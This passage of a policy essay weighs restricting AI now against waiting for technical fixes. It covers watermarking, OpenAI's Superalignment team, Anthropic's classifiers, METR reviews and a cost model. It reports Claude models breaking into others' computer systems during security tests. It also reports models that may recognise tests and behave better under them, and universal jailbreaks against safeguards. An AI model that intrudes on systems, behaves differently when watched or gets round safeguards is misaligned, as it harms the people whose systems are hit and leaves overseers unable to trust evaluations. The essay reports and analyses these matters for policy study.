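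OpenAI also developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text but held it back. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the watermark was 99.9% effective on sufficiently long passages, and that in an OpenAI survey nearly a third of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI replied that people could get around the watermark by having another model reword the text, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI for help writing in a second language. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company that is the only one to mark its text also risks losing customers, and a rule for every company would largely remove that risk.

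The EU now has such a rule, which requires providers to mark AI-made sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The rule applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December, which gave providers time to adapt existing products. The extension did not cover other transparency duties, such as those on deepfakes, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The EU made marking compulsory although researchers could still remove watermarks, so in this case the restriction came before the technical fix. The rule is too new to show whether a legal duty leads to wider marking.

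### Two promises from OpenAI

In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their work and say whether OpenAI could use it for training. OpenAI aimed to have the tool in place by 2025. At the time, authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI for copying their work, but Media Manager was not an alternative to any particular bill.

The news site TechCrunch reported at the start of 2025 that the tool had not appeared. A former employee did not remember anyone working on it. OpenAI had said the previous August that the tool was still in development, but gave no public reason for missing the date. By the end of 2025, it had released nothing under that name.

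Website owners can already ask OpenAI's crawler to stay away, but a photographer has no control over copies on other people's sites. The task was difficult because OpenAI would have had to recognise those copies, check who owned the rights and prevent false claims. It must have known about most of these problems when it chose the date.

The second, far more ambitious promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI aimed to solve the "core technical challenges" within four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It said in the announcement that success was not guaranteed.

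That December, the team published its first result, a test of whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model, as people would have to do with superintelligent AI. Researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, some of which were wrong. When the training method encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own answer over a label it disagreed with, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This showed that a strong model can do better than its teacher. But GPT-4 had no reason to deceive the weaker model, and OpenAI described the method as far from a solution.

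In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the 20% of computing power it had been promised. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed that there was much more to do.

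The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet missed the deadline, although the problem remains unsolved. If Fortune's account is right, OpenAI broke its promise of computing power within a year, even though keeping it depended only on the company's own budget. The law left OpenAI free to continue development before the team succeeded, which proposals to halt development until safety is shown would not allow.

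### Safeguards that arrived

AI companies have also kept some of their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on what they had disclosed about all eight commitments, including those on testing and security. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting trained models from theft was only 17%. The method counts non-disclosure as failure, which may be unfair for security commitments because companies have good reasons to keep those details private.

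The best example of a kept promise is Anthropic's filter against weapons misuse. In September 2023 the company published a policy that it would not release a model that could seriously help people make weapons of mass destruction until the company had stronger safeguards. The policy made release depend on the fix, but it was not a restriction in the sense used here because the company set the condition itself.

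Anthropic responded with classifiers, smaller models that check what users ask and what the main model writes. The company listed permitted and forbidden subjects, had a model produce many examples of each, including disguised requests, and trained the classifiers on them. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around the safeguards, published in early 2025, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed about 24% more computing power.

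Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every level. Anthropic deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule that out.

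So the filter was in place when the policy required it. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed another part of the policy, so that its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Like the Pentagon with its deadline for cluster munitions, Anthropic could change a condition it had set itself.

In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons in two models released six months apart. The time rose from about ten minutes for the earlier model to more than seven hours for the later one. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

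## How far does the record apply to AI?

Judging by the record so far, a promised fix has perhaps a 5% to 40% chance of working as well as its backers say. Somebody could accept those odds and still want to delay restrictions on AI, because much of the case for waiting rests on how little lawmakers know about a new technology and how much harm a mistaken rule can do, rather than on engineering.

### The case for waiting

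Early rules may aim at the wrong thing. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later. Legislators added them during negotiations. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that regulators always face this problem, because they have to guess how fast a technology will develop and in what direction. A wrong guess can lock in an early design. It can also protect the largest companies, which help shape the rules and can afford to follow them. One of Dickinson's examples is Bluesky, a small social network that stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social networks to check their users' ages. Dickinson would leave most new harms to the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which judges can adapt one case at a time.

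Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never changed and another 17% had changed only once. These figures don't show how many regulations needed changing, since a good rule can stay as it is for decades, but few rules about software stay good for that long. Thierer prefers "soft law", such as technical standards, codes of conduct and agreements among companies and campaigners, because people can revise it quickly.

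Waiting to regulate also allows time for better evidence. If regulators had waited for it before restricting genetic research, they would not have needed most of the rules that delayed the research.

Rivals may not restrict themselves. Five countries have left the landmine treaty because of a neighbour that never joined. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects an AI pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei runs Anthropic, which would lose money in a pause, but the worry is reasonable. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American restriction that lasted longer could give the lead to companies it doesn't cover.

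Finally, unlike landmines, AI may speed up the work on its own safety. In 2026 Anthropic investigated how often its Claude models had broken into other people's computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, one person working full time would have needed about 380 years to review the flagged transcripts.

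The same episode shows why people still have to check AI's work. An earlier search by an AI agent had missed some of the relevant transcripts, and these recorded a fourth break-in. Anthropic found them only while preparing files for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

AI also speeds up the work of making AI more capable. If it triples the pace of both safety and capabilities research, the fix and the danger both arrive in a third of the time. The argument for waiting for a fix therefore holds only if AI speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous" and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause.

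### The case against waiting

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem with waiting to learn a technology's harms before acting, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built factories, jobs and habits around it, and changing course has become slow and expensive. The dilemma doesn't always favour early restriction, since an early rule may be the wrong one. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

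The American car industry had reached the second stage by 1975, when the EPA felt it had to weigh clean air against the carmakers' finances. AI companies are approaching the same stage. One of the complaints that Mowshowitz (2026) repeats in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* comes from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, and is that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business, which is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith. But deals on that scale give investors, suppliers and customers a reason to oppose a later limit.

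Governments can restrict even large industries, as they eventually did by setting binding targets for Europe's carmakers. But most of the restrictions that followed a failed promise were only partial.

Failures in use are also discovered late. American auditors published their figures on the Gulf War mines eleven years after the war, and health officials took decades to recognise that low-tar cigarettes had failed. AI companies can be quicker because they keep records of what their models do. Even so, Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January 2026, which the company found only in August. The break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the finished model was on sale by August.

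A seven-month delay matters much more if nobody can undo the harm. An AI system that helped somebody start an epidemic, or that escaped its developers' control, might leave no chance to legislate afterwards. Courts can make a company compensate people its hiring software unfairly rejected, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Amodei likewise wants regulation in addition to liability, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

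Thierer accepts part of this argument. He writes that precaution is most justified when the harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life, and that risks to human existence need attention sooner than others. On his view, precaution can therefore wait for software that ranks job applicants, but perhaps not for a model that could design a pathogen. The record gives a further reason to doubt soft law where the stakes are high. Do Not Track came out of the kind of talks between companies and campaigners that Thierer recommends, and it failed because nobody had to take part.

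### How similar is AI to the older cases?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change its safeguards for every user overnight, whereas nobody could fix the M85 bomblets already lying in Lebanon. For a model run this way, a rule introduced after the first signs of trouble may be early enough.

A developer can't recall a model once somebody else has its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run it and try to remove its safeguards. Some companies publish their weights, and others could have theirs stolen. A dangerous model that has spread this way is much like a scattered minefield, except that people can duplicate it for almost nothing. Any restriction on publishing weights therefore has to come before the release.

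Tests of AI may mislead more than tests did in the older cases. Carmakers and cigarette makers designed their products to do well in a test, but a bomblet behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and may behave better then than in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Training can cause a similar problem even when the model doesn't know it is being tested. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safe or taught it to pass.

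The four break-ins involved the opposite confusion. Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and the people running the test believed this, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available check on how much such tests can establish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident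 that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

This matters for deferral because safety that comes from a model's limits disappears as the model improves. In the terms used for the older cases, the harm had not yet arrived, and nobody had shown that the fix worked. The review itself was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although they say it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

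Two other METR reviews reached similar conclusions about a different danger, AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR again found the risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

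Progress in AI is also faster than it was in refrigerants or car engines. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that it had sped up drastically since about the summer, and that companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. DuPont needed five years to bring its substitutes to market, which was soon enough to be useful, but five years in AI covers many generations of models. Fast progress makes a law go out of date sooner, as Thierer argues, but it also makes a fix harder to deliver. The exhaust that a catalytic converter had to clean changed little between 1975 and 1985, whereas a safeguard that works on this year's AI model has to work again on a more capable one next year.

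Unlike coal companies, AI companies have a commercial reason to build the fix, because customers want a model that does what they ask. Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a safety practice attracts good staff, and its competitors copy the practice to keep up. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks this works, but objects that a company trying to lead on safety by leading on capability makes everyone else go faster too. The commercial motive is probably strongest for failures that customers notice, as it was for emergency brakes. It is weaker for a rare disaster that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

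### A worked comparison

A simple formula shows which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose a government has to choose now between restricting an AI technology and deferring the restriction. After T years, it will know whether the danger is real. The other quantities are:

- c, the yearly cost of the restriction, including lost benefits
- h, the yearly harm if the danger is real and nothing restricts it
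- r, the chance that the danger is real
- H, the number of years the comparison covers
- p, the chance that a fix arrives by year T
- q, the chance that a deferred restriction is imposed if it turns out to be necessary
- s, the chance that a needless restriction is lifted

The expected losses are then

Restrict now: cT + c(H − T)[r(1 − p) + (1 − r)(1 − s)]

Defer: r[hT + (1 − p)(H − T)(qc + (1 − q)h)]

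Let c = 1, h = 4, r = 0.25, T = 5, H = 20 and p = 0.2. These numbers are invented, except for p, which is within the range given earlier for a fix that works as promised.

If the government restricts now, the first five years add 5 to the expected loss. The restriction then continues for 15 more years in two situations. In the first, the danger is real and there is no fix. This has a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and adds 3 to the expected loss. In the second, the danger was imaginary but nobody lifts the restriction. If s = 0.5, this has a probability of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and adds about 5.6.

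If the government defers, it loses nothing when the danger is imaginary. When the danger is real, five years of harm add up to a loss of 20. There is then an 80% chance of having no fix, in which case each of the remaining 15 years adds 1 with a restriction or 4 without one. Multiplying the total by 0.25, the chance that the danger is real, gives the expected loss.

| Chance that a deferred restriction comes (q) | Chance that a needless one goes (s) | Loss if restricted now | Loss if deferred |
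|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 100% | 8 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 50% | 13.6 | 8 |

The first row is a tie because the expected yearly harm (a quarter of 4) equals the yearly cost of the restriction. After that, the result depends on whether governments correct their mistakes. With these numbers, restricting now is better only if the chance that a necessary restriction never comes (1 − q) is more than 1.25 times the chance that a needless one stays (1 − s). Collingridge's advice about reversible decisions amounts to raising both q and s.

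The record gives only a rough idea of q. If any restriction counts, q is about 80%, and deferral is better unless s, the chance that a needless restriction is lifted, is at least 84%. If only a full restriction counts, q is at most 20%, and restricting now is better if s is above 36%. There is even less evidence about s. The rules on genetic research were relaxed within three years, but that is one case, and biologists had both the evidence and a strong wish to get back to work.

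A better chance of a fix helps deferral less than one might expect. Suppose q = 0.5 and s = 1, and waiting lets AI speed up safety research, so that p rises under deferral but stays at 0.2 under a restriction. Under deferral, p would have to reach 0.68 to do as well as restricting now. The loss from the restriction itself, c, has a larger effect. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so holding it back might mean losing a great deal. If c is 2 instead of 1, restricting now loses 16 and deferral loses only 14.

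The formula leaves out several things, and they don't all favour the same side:

- It treats harm as a steady yearly amount that stops once a restriction begins. If a real danger also carried a 10% chance of a permanent loss worth 100 during the five-year wait, deferral would lose another 2.5.
- It assumes that a restriction works. If rivals abroad caused half the harm anyway, a restriction would prevent much less of it for the same cost.
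- It uses the same p for both choices. A restriction gives companies more reason to finish the fix, as it did with CFCs, but it could also deny safety researchers the advanced models they need to study.
- It assumes that the government learns the truth after T years whatever it does. Restricting a technology may postpone that discovery, and q may fall the longer the industry grows.
- It offers only two choices, when a government could restrict the most dangerous uses and leave the rest alone.

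### Who decides whether the fix works?

Several recent proposals try to avoid choosing between restrictions and technical fixes by restricting development until someone has shown that a fix makes it safe. Their effect would depend on who judges the fix, what evidence they use, and what happens if the fix fails.

Under its own safety framework, an AI company runs most of the tests, judges the results and decides what outsiders see. When METR measured how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

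If the fix fails, the company can delay its model or rewrite its framework, much as the Pentagon cancelled its own 2018 deadline. Anthropic has now done both. Calvin charges that the third version of its policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not show that the risk was under control. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Then, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lifland estimates that this postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The six weeks may still help protect the model's weights from theft.

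Amodei's essay of the same day proposes a law that would move the decision out of the company. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the most advanced models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over it, because the science of measuring such risks is immature.

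One part of the proposal doesn't require anyone to judge a fix. It would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. The company could presumably still use the model for safety research, which would give safety work a small head start. Lifland calculates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept to the rule throughout.

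On 30 November, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. OpenAI does not treat alignment as a complete fix, arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

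A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Using this measure could help companies agree on where a threshold lies. But it measures ability, and a model with excellent safeguards can have the same perplexity as one with none.

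The strictest condition was proposed a year earlier, in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Like California's law on nuclear waste, this would keep developers from going ahead if the fix never came. Unlike that law, which named the bodies that had to approve a disposal method, the statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed.

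| Arrangement | Who judges the fix? | On what evidence? | What happens if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own framework | The company, with outside reviewers | Its own tests and monitoring, partly secret | It delays the model or changes the framework |
| Amodei's proposed law | Government agencies or licensed testers | Mandatory tests, risk assessments and evaluators inside the company | The government can block training or release |
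| OpenAI's shared limits | The companies, unless a government takes over the role | Perplexity for ability; proof that safeguards work | Companies stay below the next threshold |
| October 2025 statement | Scientists and the public | Broad scientific consensus and public support | The prohibition stays |

All of these arrangements need evidence that researchers don't yet know how to produce. Cotra worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies rarely make claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Even an honest evaluator may therefore be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. In that case, development would stay banned under the October 2025 statement, and companies would have to wait at the threshold under OpenAI's proposal. Under Amodei's law, a company could probably go ahead if the government had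 to show that the risk was unacceptable. But Amodei also suggests blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, and if the company had to prove those improvements, the lack of evidence would stop it.
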